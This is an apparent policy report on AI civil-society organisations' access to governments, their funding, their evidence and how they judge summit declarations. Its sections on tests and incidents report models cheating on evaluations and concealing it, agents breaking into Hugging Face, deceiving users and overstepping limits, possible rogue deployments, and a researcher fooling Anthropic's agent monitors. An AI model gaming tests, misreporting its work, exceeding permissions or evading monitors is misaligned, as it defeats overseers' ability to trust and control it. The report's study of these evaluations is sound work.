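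India consulted civil society extensively and gave it many chances to speak, but the organisers did not allow it to attend on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were present. More than 90 countries signed the declaration, including the United States and China, but Hickok and colleagues found that the wider participation had done little to connect civil society's discussions with the decisions.

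### The Élysée meeting, November 2026

President Macron's meeting of 9 November was much smaller. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported three days earlier that he had invited practitioners, researchers and people from industry. About fifty people took part, some by video, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) listed the leaders of eight other states, the American treasury secretary, the United Nations, the OECD and seven AI companies. It named Bengio among the researchers and mentioned "representatives of civil society" without naming any.

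These representatives attended the meeting, but by then it was probably too late to change much. The Élysée published the Paris Call the same evening, so officials must have drafted most of it in advance. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three of the companies that signed, Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia, were not among the seven on the Élysée's list of participants, so companies evidently did not need to attend to agree to the text. The communiqué also presented the meeting as a continuation of one between government leaders and the heads of AI laboratories at the G7 in Évian in June. An outside organisation would have had to attend that earlier meeting to influence the agenda, and the Élysée mentioned no civil-society participants there.

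### Granted participation, and the case for a small room

Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak but largely exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions. They blame the structure of the summit series, which has no secretariat and no settled way to choose hosts or plan several years ahead, so each host government invents its own procedure. Organisations learn the next procedure late, and have to raise money and book travel for a summit whose purpose may have changed. No one tracks whether governments delivered what they promised at the previous summit.

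What happened to the consultation's recommendations in Paris supports the complaint, but the complaint is weaker as a general claim. A recommendation can be missing from a declaration because nobody read it, or because ministers read it and disagreed, and civil-society organisations have no right to have their recommendations adopted. The complaint is strongest where organisations cannot tell which of these happened.

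Hosts have reasons to keep meetings small. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reported Clifford's explanation that Bletchley Park was a small venue and that he wanted a tightly focused summit, unlike the United Nations climate conferences. Ministers and chief executives may also speak more frankly when nobody present plans to publish an account of the meeting, and some evidence about how models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons should not circulate widely. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was not a host, also wanted a narrower process. He argued that covering extreme risks, economic growth and present-day harms in one summit would weaken the results on all of them, and that security risks needed their own channels, closely connected to technical experts.

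These are decent arguments for a short guest list, but they don't justify keeping the list and the agenda secret until the last moment, or giving companies with a direct commercial interest more seats than people with none. Confidentiality might justify excluding everyone without a security clearance, but that would also exclude most chief executives.

Hosts could fix part of this with little effort. Hickok and colleagues want a standard process for receiving and synthesising contributions, and "mingled tracks" in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. They point to earlier practice in internet governance, such as NETmundial, a 2014 meeting in São Paulo. Its organisers put a draft online for public comment, then took remarks from governments, companies, civil society and academics in turn. A summit host could at least publish a draft declaration a month ahead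 and explain afterwards why it had rejected the main proposals. The EU's Code of Practice, a far more technical text, went through a similar process.

### Fellowships, contracts and job changes

Summits are the visible part of access. Much of the practical influence comes from people who work inside governments, or for them, between meetings.

In a fellowship, an outside organisation recruits a specialist and pays them to work in a legislator's office or a government department, typically for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress this way since 1973. In a secondment, an employer lends a member of staff, who can return to their old job afterwards. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and some non-profits, initially for up to two years. A fellow in Congress may write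 the questions for a hearing, sit in on meetings with lobbyists and comment on a draft bill. Hardly anyone from civil society has such close access to the drafting of a text at a summit.

Organisations can also influence regulators through evaluation contracts. Segerie describes himself as an official evaluator from 2026 to 2028 for the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. CeSIA's partners in the contract are Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp. They work on harmful manipulation, and his part is risk modelling, which means setting out the steps by which a model could cause harm and estimating how likely and how serious each would be. This work influences what the regulator looks for when it examines a company.

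People also move between these organisations and government. Carly Kind, the first director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, became Australia's privacy commissioner in 2024. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which was on the Bletchley list and from which METR grew. He became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024. Kak had advised the Federal Trade Commission before she represented AI Now at Bletchley. Segerie says that former participants in ML4Good, the training programme he founded, now work at the EU AI Office.

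Governments get expertise this way that they would struggle to hire at civil-service salaries, and research organisations learn how officials make decisions. The risk is that an organisation softens its criticism of a ministry that employs its alumni or pays it. CeSIA offers an unusually clear test, because it attacked the Commission's plan to simplify the AI Act in a newsletter in November 2025, before the period of its evaluation contract. Anyone can compare that newsletter with what CeSIA publishes about the Commission between now and 2028. CeSIA still criticises the French government, which it has advised. The day after Macron announced the Paris Call, Stanciuc reported the group's verdict that it lacked teeth.

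Comparing newsletters is a slow way to find a conflict of interest, and a few rules would help more:

- A ministry or regulator could publish each contract with a research organisation, with its value and any limits on what the organisation may say in public.
- The people who evaluate a company for the regulator could stay out of their own organisation's campaigns about that company.
- Officials who arrive from a non-profit could declare its funders, and for a year or two leave decisions about its grants and contracts to colleagues.

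### Who pays

The Ada Lovelace Institute gets its core funding from the Nuffield Foundation, which was endowed by the car manufacturer William Morris. The foundation doesn't sell AI, and its endowment means it can support unpopular work for years. Amnesty International relies mostly on members and small donors, and refuses government money for its research and campaigning. METR is funded by donations, the largest of which came through the Audacious Project, a scheme that pools gifts from wealthy donors. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free model access and computing credits. CeSIA is more exposed to government influence, because the European Commission funds ML4Good and pays for evaluations.

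Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the most important donor in AI safety. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave $55 million to start Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019, and it has funded GovAI and the Center for AI Safety, both of which were on the Bletchley list. It also granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its then chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, in which Moskovitz was an early investor.

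A donor can influence a field without giving orders. If a foundation worried about extreme risks funds people who already share that worry, the field will contain more of them than it otherwise would, even if every grantee is sincere. Officials can then mistake submissions from several of its grantees for independent agreement. The same holds for organisations that depend on foundations mainly interested in civil rights or competition policy, though none of these foundations seems to have as large a share of its field.

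If an organisation published every large donor, with amounts and dates, officials could allow for possible donor influence. It can also limit how much of its budget comes from one source, and state in the grant agreement that the donor can't see or change findings before publication. The limit is hard for a new organisation to follow, because often only one donor is willing to risk funding it.

### The dispute over fellows in Congress

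In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that recruits and trains the fellows. Critics cited in the article feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as discrimination. They also pointed out that licensing the most advanced models, a policy popular among people worried about catastrophe, could protect established developers from new competitors, and that Open Philanthropy had connections to two of those developers.

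Horizon denied using its fellows to promote a policy agenda. Its defenders could also point out that the host offices choose and supervise their fellows, and that privately funded fellowships were decades old. In December 2023 Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for a group of AI fellows that the AAAS had placed in Congress. Without foundation money, the offices might well have turned to fellows whose funders had a more direct interest in the legislation.

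Supervision is a partial safeguard. A senator can ignore a fellow's advice, and has good reason to if it would embarrass her. But she may not notice which options the fellow left out, because she hired the fellow to cover a subject nobody else in the office understood. Bordelon did not show that a fellow had changed a bill to suit Open Philanthropy, which would have been a much more serious charge than the one he made.

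Congress could reduce the conflict by publishing each fellow's name, office, dates and ultimate funder, even when the money passes through an intermediary. It could also bar fellows from matters in which their funder has a direct financial interest, so that a company-funded fellow could not work on AI liability, for instance. Best of all, Congress could pay for its own technical staff. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on such subjects.

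### Evaluators need the developer's permission

METR refuses fees but still depends on developers for access to unreleased models. The developer decides when access starts, how long it lasts and what the evaluators can see. METR said it did its April 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time. For GPT-5 that August, OpenAI gave METR more access, including to the model's reasoning traces, and answered questions about how it had trained the model. In exchange, METR agreed to let OpenAI's communications and legal staff review and approve its report, and disclosed this in the report.

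The second arrangement probably produced the better evaluation, because the reasoning traces can show whether a model is deliberately underperforming during a test. It also gave the company a veto. METR disclosed this, so readers can allow for it, but outsiders cannot tell what the report would have contained without the review, or whether METR would have lost access to the next model if the report had been harsher.

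OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems created by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, and had access to much of it. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3 with a striking score on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for transparency. The score may have been sound, but the delay gave people a reason to doubt it.

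In every report, evaluators could state which version they tested, for how long, what they asked for and didn't get, and who could change the text. Developers could still remove genuine secrets, but within a short deadline and with each removal visibly marked. According to ABC Color's summary of the Paris Call, developers promise to make it easier for "qualified" independent experts to assess their models, but a company that can decide who is qualified keeps most of its present control.

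The more thorough solution is to stop developers from deciding who evaluates their models. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Those experts would depend on the Commission rather than the developer, which is a reason to publish their contracts too.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to non-profits that had criticised it. In October NBC News counted at least seven recipients, including the Midas Project and Encode, a sponsor of California's SB 53. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August, while the legislature was still considering the bill. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who founded the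 Midas Project, said the company had asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his organisation had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

OpenAI said the subpoena arose from its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding organisations that had taken his side. He called the subpoena an ordinary step in litigation. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics.

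OpenAI was in litigation with Musk and could reasonably ask whether he was paying groups that filed briefs supporting him, so its explanation is somewhat convincing in Encode's case. It is less convincing for the Midas Project, which had not filed a brief and had also criticised Musk's own company, xAI. Nor does it explain why OpenAI requested records of conversations with journalists and legislators. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that what the company was doing "doesn't seem great".

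Whatever OpenAI intended, a subpoena is a far greater burden for a small organisation than for the company. An organisation with perhaps two or three employees has to find a lawyer, preserve its records and negotiate over what to hand over. Johnston said that insurers had also refused to cover the Midas Project because of the dispute. Former employees of AI companies may decide not to talk to a watchdog if they think their messages could end up with their old employer's lawyers.

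American law already offers some protection. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that subpoenas someone outside the case must take reasonable steps to avoid imposing an undue burden, and a judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that does. But somebody has to pay a lawyer to ask the judge for this. Many state laws against lawsuits meant to silence critics are little help, because they mainly protect people a company has sued, and these organisations had received demands in somebody else's case. A shared legal defence fund would help, and so would requiring a party that demands documents from a small non-profit to pay the non-profit's costs. Organisations that publish their donors would also be better placed to ask a judge to limit a subpoena, since they would already have answered the question about funding.

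## What evidence do they use?

Civil-society research organisations mostly rely on tests of AI models, accounts of incidents, opinion polls, comparisons with other industries, and syntheses of expert work. An organisation that discloses all its donors can still give officials weak evidence, and officials can check some of these types of evidence much more easily than others.

### Tests of models and safeguards

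In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR had access to the final version, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). As with GPT-5, OpenAI had to approve what METR published.

METR used a suite of software tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to more than a day. From the results it estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In a simple form:

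P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, b sets how steeply the chance of success falls, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol often broke the rules of METR's tests or exploited loopholes in them, and METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the figure at about 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* puts it above 270 hours if they count as successes. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so the two larger figures are mostly extrapolation. METR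 did not consider any of the three figures robust.

This would make a risk threshold hard to apply. If a developer's safety framework required extra safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the threshold under METR's usual scoring and well above it under either alternative. The result would depend on the rule about cheating, which few officials would think to ask about.

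Tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot, because another tester might succeed with better instructions or more attempts. An 11-hour time horizon on software tasks also doesn't mean that the model can do 11 hours of somebody's job.

The cheating was arguably a more useful finding than any of the three numbers, and METR was not the only tester to see it. In July *Attachez vos ceintures*, an issue of CeSIA's newsletter, reported that every frontier model tested by Britain's AI Security Institute had tried to cheat in cybersecurity exercises, and that some had not admitted it when the testers asked.

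Research organisations can test a safeguard by attacking it. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher, acting in place of a model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors could not read the researcher's notes, and METR thinks they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could. It concluded that current models, whose reasoning the company can read, would find such an attack very hard. That conclusion depends on models continuing to reason where people can see it.

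Governments evidently value this kind of evidence, because they have started producing it themselves. Besides the European contract that CeSIA shares, the American standards agency NIST has agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Outside testers remain useful as a check on official testers if they can get access.

### Incidents

Sceptics find real damage by an AI system harder to dismiss than a worrying test result, which they can reject because the testers set up the situation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's independent investigation gave officials an account of the agents' behaviour that did not come only from OpenAI.

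A single incident shows that something can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does. METR has collected incidents from companies' published safety documents, companies' private reports and its own tests. It rates each on how far the agent knowingly exceeded what its user had allowed and on what the agent did to hide this. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish them or appear to. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

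Outsiders cannot check the private reports, and a company that looks harder for incidents will have more to report. Nobody has published the number of runs without incidents, so the incident rate cannot be calculated. An increase in reported incidents could mean that agents are behaving worse, that more people are using them, or that companies have become more honest.

CeSIA's claim that AI incidents happen daily because developers assess themselves goes further than the evidence allows. Self-assessment may be part of the reason, but showing this would require comparing incident rates under self-assessment with rates under independent checks. No country has yet had compulsory independent checks for long enough to allow that comparison.

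Incident reports are useful to officials mainly when they follow a standard format. In their *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research* (2026), the Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA asked researchers what stops people reporting AI-enabled cyber threats, and whether existing systems, such as the shared catalogue of software vulnerabilities, could be adapted.

### Opinion polls

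In May 2026 CeSIA published a poll it had commissioned from OpinionWay, a French polling company. *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* reports that only 8% of French people wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, and 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily.

CeSIA named the pollster and said that it had paid for the poll, but left the sample size, the fieldwork dates and the exact wording of this question out of its newsletter. It also didn't report the answers of the other respondents, who may have wanted AI to continue at its present pace or slow a little, or may have had no opinion. A critic could use the same figures to write that 58% of the French did not ask for a slowdown.

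OpinionWay normally supplies these details. For a poll on President Macron's economic record, OpinionWay (2025) reported questioning 1,016 people online on 7 and 8 May, with quotas for sex, age, occupation, region and size of town. It gave a margin of error of 1.4 to 3.1 points for a sample of 1,000. If CeSIA's sample was about as large, the margin is under 2 points on the 8% and about 3 points on the 42%, so sampling error can't explain the gap between them, though the wording could explain some of it.

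Elabe and Public First also polled French adults on similar questions that year, for different sponsors. Xinhua's *Près de deux Français sur trois utilisent des outils d'IA (Sondage)* (2026) reported the Elabe poll, and Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* reported the Public First poll.

| Pollster and sponsor | Sample and fieldwork | Choice | Result |
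|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionWay for CeSIA | Not given in CeSIA's newsletter | Speed AI up, or slow it sharply or pause it (other answers not reported) | 8% to 42% |
| Elabe for the Hauts-de-France region | 1,503 adults, 1–2 June 2026 | Strong regulation even if it slows innovation, or rules that keep a balance with innovation | 46% to 43% |
| Public First for Politico | 2,094 adults online, 13–15 September 2026 | Suspend development of the most advanced models, or continue it | 48.3% to 33.4% |
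| Public First for Politico | The same | Let France fall behind in exchange for safer AI, or refuse to fall behind | 42.6% to 40.2% |

The Public First poll, paid for by a news organisation, supports CeSIA's broad finding that more people want to pause than to continue. It also supports CeSIA's claim that this view crosses party lines, since 55.8% of left-alliance voters, 50.6% of those backing Macron's coalition and 48.4% of National Rally voters chose a pause.

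Majority support for AI rules shrinks when a question mentions a drawback. In Ipsos' *Vivre avec l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), nearly nine in ten people across 11 countries favoured legal rules for AI. CeSIA found almost eight in ten in favour of international agreements to ban AI uses that threaten human life or fundamental rights, a proposal that is hard to oppose. Elabe's respondents split almost evenly when told that strong regulation might slow innovation. On falling behind other countries, the gap was 2.4 points, less than the sampling error of roughly 4 points on such a difference. The French public wants AI to be safer, but these polls don't show how much it would give up for that.

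Survey results also depend on who answers. In *Les enjeux du numérique et du développement de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, Gérard, Reich and Riedler (2025) found that people who don't use AI were particularly critical of it. The quotas OpinionWay listed in 2025 don't include AI use, so an online sample could easily contain too few non-users and understate public concern.

CeSIA argued that its poll results gave France a democratic mandate to lead on AI safety at the G7. In the same newsletter, it acknowledged that France was backing the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules, a delay that took effect in July. The French government also collects public opinion through its public-transformation directorate, DITP. In a DITP consultation for the national council on AI and digital affairs, 58% of participants wanted the state to educate citizens about AI, 54% wanted regulation, and 54% wanted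 support for French and European companies. Participants chose whether to take part, so the results are a weaker guide to opinion across France than CeSIA's poll, even though some details of that poll are missing.

### Aircraft and banks

Comparisons with other industries are easy to produce and remember. They can show that a rule is workable, because another industry already follows it. Whether AI needs the same rule depends on whether it resembles that industry in the ways that make the rule necessary there.

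In its July newsletter, CeSIA compared the regulation of AI with that of large aircraft. The European standard for these aircraft, CS-25, is 1,389 pages long and requires that any failure capable of destroying the aircraft have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, or less than once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) checks the manufacturer's case, and its own pilots take part in the test flights. Under the AI Act, CeSIA says, developers evaluate themselves against thresholds of acceptable risk they have chosen.

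CeSIA's comparison between aviation and AI is strongest on who does the checking. Aircraft manufacturers know far more about their planes than EASA does, as AI developers do about their models, but Europe still doesn't let manufacturers approve their own aircraft alone. CeSIA slightly overstates the contrast with AI. The AI Act doesn't require independent evaluation before a model goes on sale, but the Code of Practice often requires it of companies that sign, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to arrange its own evaluations.

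The comparison is much weaker for the one-in-a-billion figure. Aircraft engineers can justify that figure because they have measured how often parts fail and they install backups. If a plane has three hydraulic systems, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, all three will fail together once in a billion hours. Nobody has comparable failure rates for a language model. Adding a second copy of the model to supervise the first doesn't reduce the risk in the same way, because both copies have the same weaknesses. If a regulator demanded a one-in-a-billion figure today, AI developers would have to make it up.

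Aviation also shows that outside checking can lose its independence. The American regulator, the FAA, delegated much of the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. But CeSIA's claim that aviation grew because of its safety standards has some historical support. In the 1920s, American aircraft companies asked for federal regulation because they thought the public would not fly without it.

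CeSIA used banking before the 2008 crisis in its recruitment post of 2026. It recalled that Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned central bankers in 2005 that new financial instruments had not made the world safer. Lawrence Summers, a former American treasury secretary, called the premise "slightly Luddite". CeSIA named four weaknesses that people had pointed out before the crisis and nobody had fixed:

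- Banks used statistical models of their own design to work out how much capital they needed.
- Supervisors in a voluntary programme could look at the books but not compel changes.
- Rating agencies took their fees from the firms whose products they graded.
- Lobbyists influenced which institutions the rules covered.

The first two have close counterparts in AI, where developers set their own thresholds and evaluators see only what developers let them see. The US Securities and Exchange Commission ran the voluntary programme for five large investment banks until September 2008, when its chairman closed it, saying that voluntary regulation does not work. The rating agencies are a looser match for evaluators like METR, which needs the companies' cooperation but doesn't charge them.

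But CeSIA's goal in the same post is to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones, and the banking example supports that goal less clearly. Commercial banks had binding capital rules before 2008, and some of them, including Citigroup, still needed a government rescue. Those rules let large banks use their own models to measure trading risk. A law that requires AI developers to assess themselves could fail in the same way. The 2008 crisis better supports the view that someone other than the company must do the measuring, whether the rule is binding or voluntary.

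Rajan is also a convenient example for a recruitment post because he turned out to be right. Plenty of economists have predicted crises that never came. Banks and AI companies also fail differently. Banks collapsed through debt and panic, and accountants could eventually count the losses in money, whereas specialists do not agree on a unit for the risk from an AI system.

Officials use analogies mainly to choose what kind of institution to build, and those analogies can come from people outside government. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that an industry-funded body overseen by the United States should test the most powerful models. CeSIA reported that he took the idea from the watchdog for American financial markets, and that the Trump administration was said to be studying something similar. CeSIA itself used the comparison with finance to argue against examiners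 who depend on the firms they examine, while Hassabis used it as a model for an examiner funded by the industry.

### Syntheses of expert work

A synthesis summarises what many specialists have written and shows officials where they agree. The most ambitious is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and around 100 experts contribute to. A minister who reads it should learn which risks researchers have demonstrated and which they still dispute. But the report takes months to write, and models change in the meantime.

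In 2026 CeSIA synthesised the 1,534 submissions that governments, companies, universities and civil-society organisations sent to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance. It reported that 73% cited safety, that nine in ten proposed at least one governance measure, and that binding instruments were more popular than voluntary ones, even among companies.

This count shows what the submitters wrote, which is useful to diplomats who can't read 1,534 documents. But CeSIA presented it as evidence of what the world wants from AI governance, and organisations that write to the United Nations about AI governance are more likely than most to favour it. Counting mentions also doesn't test whether the submitters had good grounds for their views. CeSIA had spoken at a consultation for the same dialogue, so it was summarising a debate it was taking part in. Its best defence against a charge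 of bias is that it put every submission and supporting quotation online, so critics can repeat the count.

By contrast, when CeSIA and the Paris Peace Forum ran a consultation that May to prepare material for G7 digital ministries, they promised to keep answers confidential and use them only in aggregated or anonymous form unless a contributor agreed otherwise. Researchers may therefore be franker about their funders, but ministries will have to trust the organisers' summary. That summary could contain errors, as one of the questionnaires does. The funders' questionnaire dates IBM's estimate of $4.88 million for the average cost of a data breach to 2025, while the researchers' questionnaire correctly dates it to 2024. IBM's 2025 estimate was lower.

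### How officials weigh evidence

There is little research on how officials judge evidence about AI, but other fields have good studies. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials. The officials were willing to pay for the results of studies, changed their beliefs when they saw them, and gave more weight to larger samples. When the researchers told mayors about evidence that reminder letters make people pay their taxes, the chance that the municipality sent such letters rose by 10 percentage points.

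In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that policymakers responded more to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to how uncertain an estimate was. Neglecting uncertainty is a serious problem when interpreting model tests. In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at no less than 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. An official who remembers only the 16-hour figure would not know how uncertain it is.

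A systematic review by Kathryn Oliver and colleagues (2014), covering 145 studies mostly about health policy, found that timely access to relevant research and good relationships with researchers mattered most to whether policymakers used evidence. This favours organisations with staff in the cities where policy is made, whatever the quality of their evidence. It also suggests that publishing a decent poll before a G7 meeting will have more influence than publishing an excellent one afterwards.

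These studies probably overstate how far evidence alone will move AI policy, because Brazilian mayors could copy a cheap policy that had already worked elsewhere, whereas no trial has yet shown that mandatory audits reduce AI accidents. The organisers of the G7 consultation described the scientific basis for policy on AI and cybersecurity as thin, and asked funders how they measured the policy impact of the research they paid for.

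### Choosing evidence to fit a position

Critics say these organisations decide what they want and then look for evidence. CeSIA gives some support to this criticism. In its recruitment post, it described the gap between what citizens want and what institutions do as "underexploited", which is how a campaigner talks about a poll. It was also unlikely to compare AI with an industry that had flourished under light regulation.

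Organisations can use poll results selectively without saying anything false. Xinhua's headline about the Elabe poll gave the share of French people who use AI, while Boursorama's headline for *L'IA est utilisée par deux Français sur trois* (2026) added that most people still see AI as a threat. Confrontations Europe (2025), a French think tank, reported that 60% expected AI to be good for companies and only 47% for society, and interpreted this as caution rather than rejection. CeSIA could have used the same numbers as evidence of distrust.

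The pressure can also make reports milder. In February and March 2026 METR studied whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on the GPT-5 arrangement. But METR let any company withdraw silently until that company had approved the release of its information, so readers can't know whether one did. METR also admitted that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its decisions.

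Like civil-society organisations, AI developers choose which evidence to present, and they have far more to choose from. That is a good reason to listen to outside organisations, but it doesn't make those organisations' choice of evidence more reliable.

Publishing methods is the easiest protection. For example, METR gave three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers who disagree with its rule on cheating can use a different figure. METR has also published a note on how its modelling assumptions affect time horizons, and in March 2026 it corrected a problem that had inflated recent models' results by up to a fifth. Organisations that run polls can likewise publish the full questionnaire and every answer, including those that don't help their case.

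Preregistration means publishing the question and the method of analysis before collecting the data. An organisation that had registered a poll could not quietly drop a question because it disliked the answers. An evaluator could also fix in advance what counts as cheating and what result would change its conclusion. This works less well for tests of new models, because the models find loopholes that nobody thought to list. An evaluator can still register the main analysis and label anything it adds later.

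In an adversarial review, someone who expects the opposite result looks for mistakes before publication. METR reviews companies' work this way, as it did with Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research. The four companies saw a draft of METR's own report a week early, but they were unlikely to object that it was too lenient. METR would learn more from one reviewer who thinks it goes easy on developers and another who thinks rogue deployments are far-fetched. CeSIA could ask a business federation to help write its next questionnaire, then publish any wording they couldn't agree on.

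## How do they judge whether a declaration has real safety content?

Research organisations judge a summit declaration mainly by reading it closely, because it usually appears in the evening and journalists want a verdict by the next morning, while a poll or a model test takes weeks. They look for its safety content, which is the part that would require a signatory to act differently in order to reduce risk. A sentence can be true and important without having any. For instance, a promise to work towards trustworthy AI gives a government's officials nothing new to do.

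### Eight tests

The organisations have no common checklist, but their verdicts on past texts and their demands for new ones can be summarised as about eight questions. Few organisations ask all eight.

The most basic question is whether the text contains a specific action. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation, judged the statement from the February 2025 Paris summit in *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*. It welcomed the mention of information integrity (roughly, the reliability of the news and facts that reach the public), which the 2024 declaration had left out, but warned that the signatories had not committed themselves to concrete measures. A text without a specific action can still raise a subject that governments had ignored, but nobody can say afterwards whether a signatory complied.

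A commitment also needs to name who is responsible for the action. If states and companies jointly promise that "we will improve reporting", each can assume that another will do it. Hickok and colleagues found the same weakness in the summit series as a whole, which has no secretariat. A commitment need not name anyone when every signatory can carry it out alone, for example by publishing a document.

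The Centre for Future Generations wanted risk thresholds, and CeSIA wants red lines, which are stricter because they rule something out altogether. If a declaration has neither, a company can keep all its promises about testing, find that its model is dangerous, and release it anyway.

Deadlines are the easiest of the eight to add, because they need no new science. Without one, a signatory can always say it is still working on its promise, and so never breaks it. In September 2025 CeSIA, the Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley) launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on red lines, with ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026.

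Outside verification was the main demand of the joint statement that AI Now and others published at Bletchley. CeSIA often argues for it by comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, its newsletter on the New Delhi summit, argued that a similar agency for AI could set common red lines and check that countries respected them. The comparison is imperfect because the IAEA's safety standards don't bind its members, and its safety review teams come when a government invites them. Its compulsory inspections rest on treaties and are meant to stop governments from diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors can also physically measure what they are checking, for example by weighing uranium. The IAEA is therefore a good precedent for verification only where states have first accepted a legal duty.

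CeSIA's main complaint about New Delhi was that the text set no consequences for breach. Such a text relies on embarrassment, which works better on companies known for caution. American companies face a little more risk than the wording of these texts suggests, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. It has done so when firms broke their published privacy policies, but it would be harder to show that consumers relied on a promise about testing for cyberattacks.

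The coalition behind the 2024 French consultation wanted follow-up through its report card on companies' promises. If the next meeting opens with a list of who did what, signatories have a date to prepare for even when the declaration contains no dates.

The last test is whether the states and companies that matter are present. Journalists seem to use it more than research organisations do, perhaps because it is quick to apply. Stanciuc and BetaKit both listed the notable absentees from the Paris Call. CeSIA gives the test less weight, and argued after New Delhi that an American veto does not prevent other countries from moving forward.

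These tests conflict in practice. The American and Chinese governments both signed the New Delhi Declaration, and it is hard to believe they would have signed it if it had contained a red line with inspections. An organisation will therefore prefer weak texts if it cares most about who signed, and texts with few signatories if it cares most about content.

### Verbs in the Paris Call

The Dutch government published the full English text of the Paris Call on Government.nl. The text uses several verbs for what the signatories are doing, and most of its safety content depends on the choice of verb.

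To "commit" is to promise future conduct, to "recognize" is to accept that something is valuable or necessary, and to "acknowledge" is to accept that something is true. One way to tell them apart is to ask how a signatory could break its word. A government that commits to opening a confidential channel breaks its word if it doesn't open one, while a government that recognizes the value of reporting could do so only by announcing that reporting has no value. None of these verbs creates a legal duty in a political text, but a watchdog can at least check a promise that a government could break.

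The drafters also used weaker forms of "commit". For example, developers "are committed to working on" a clear governance structure, which a company could do for years without finishing one.

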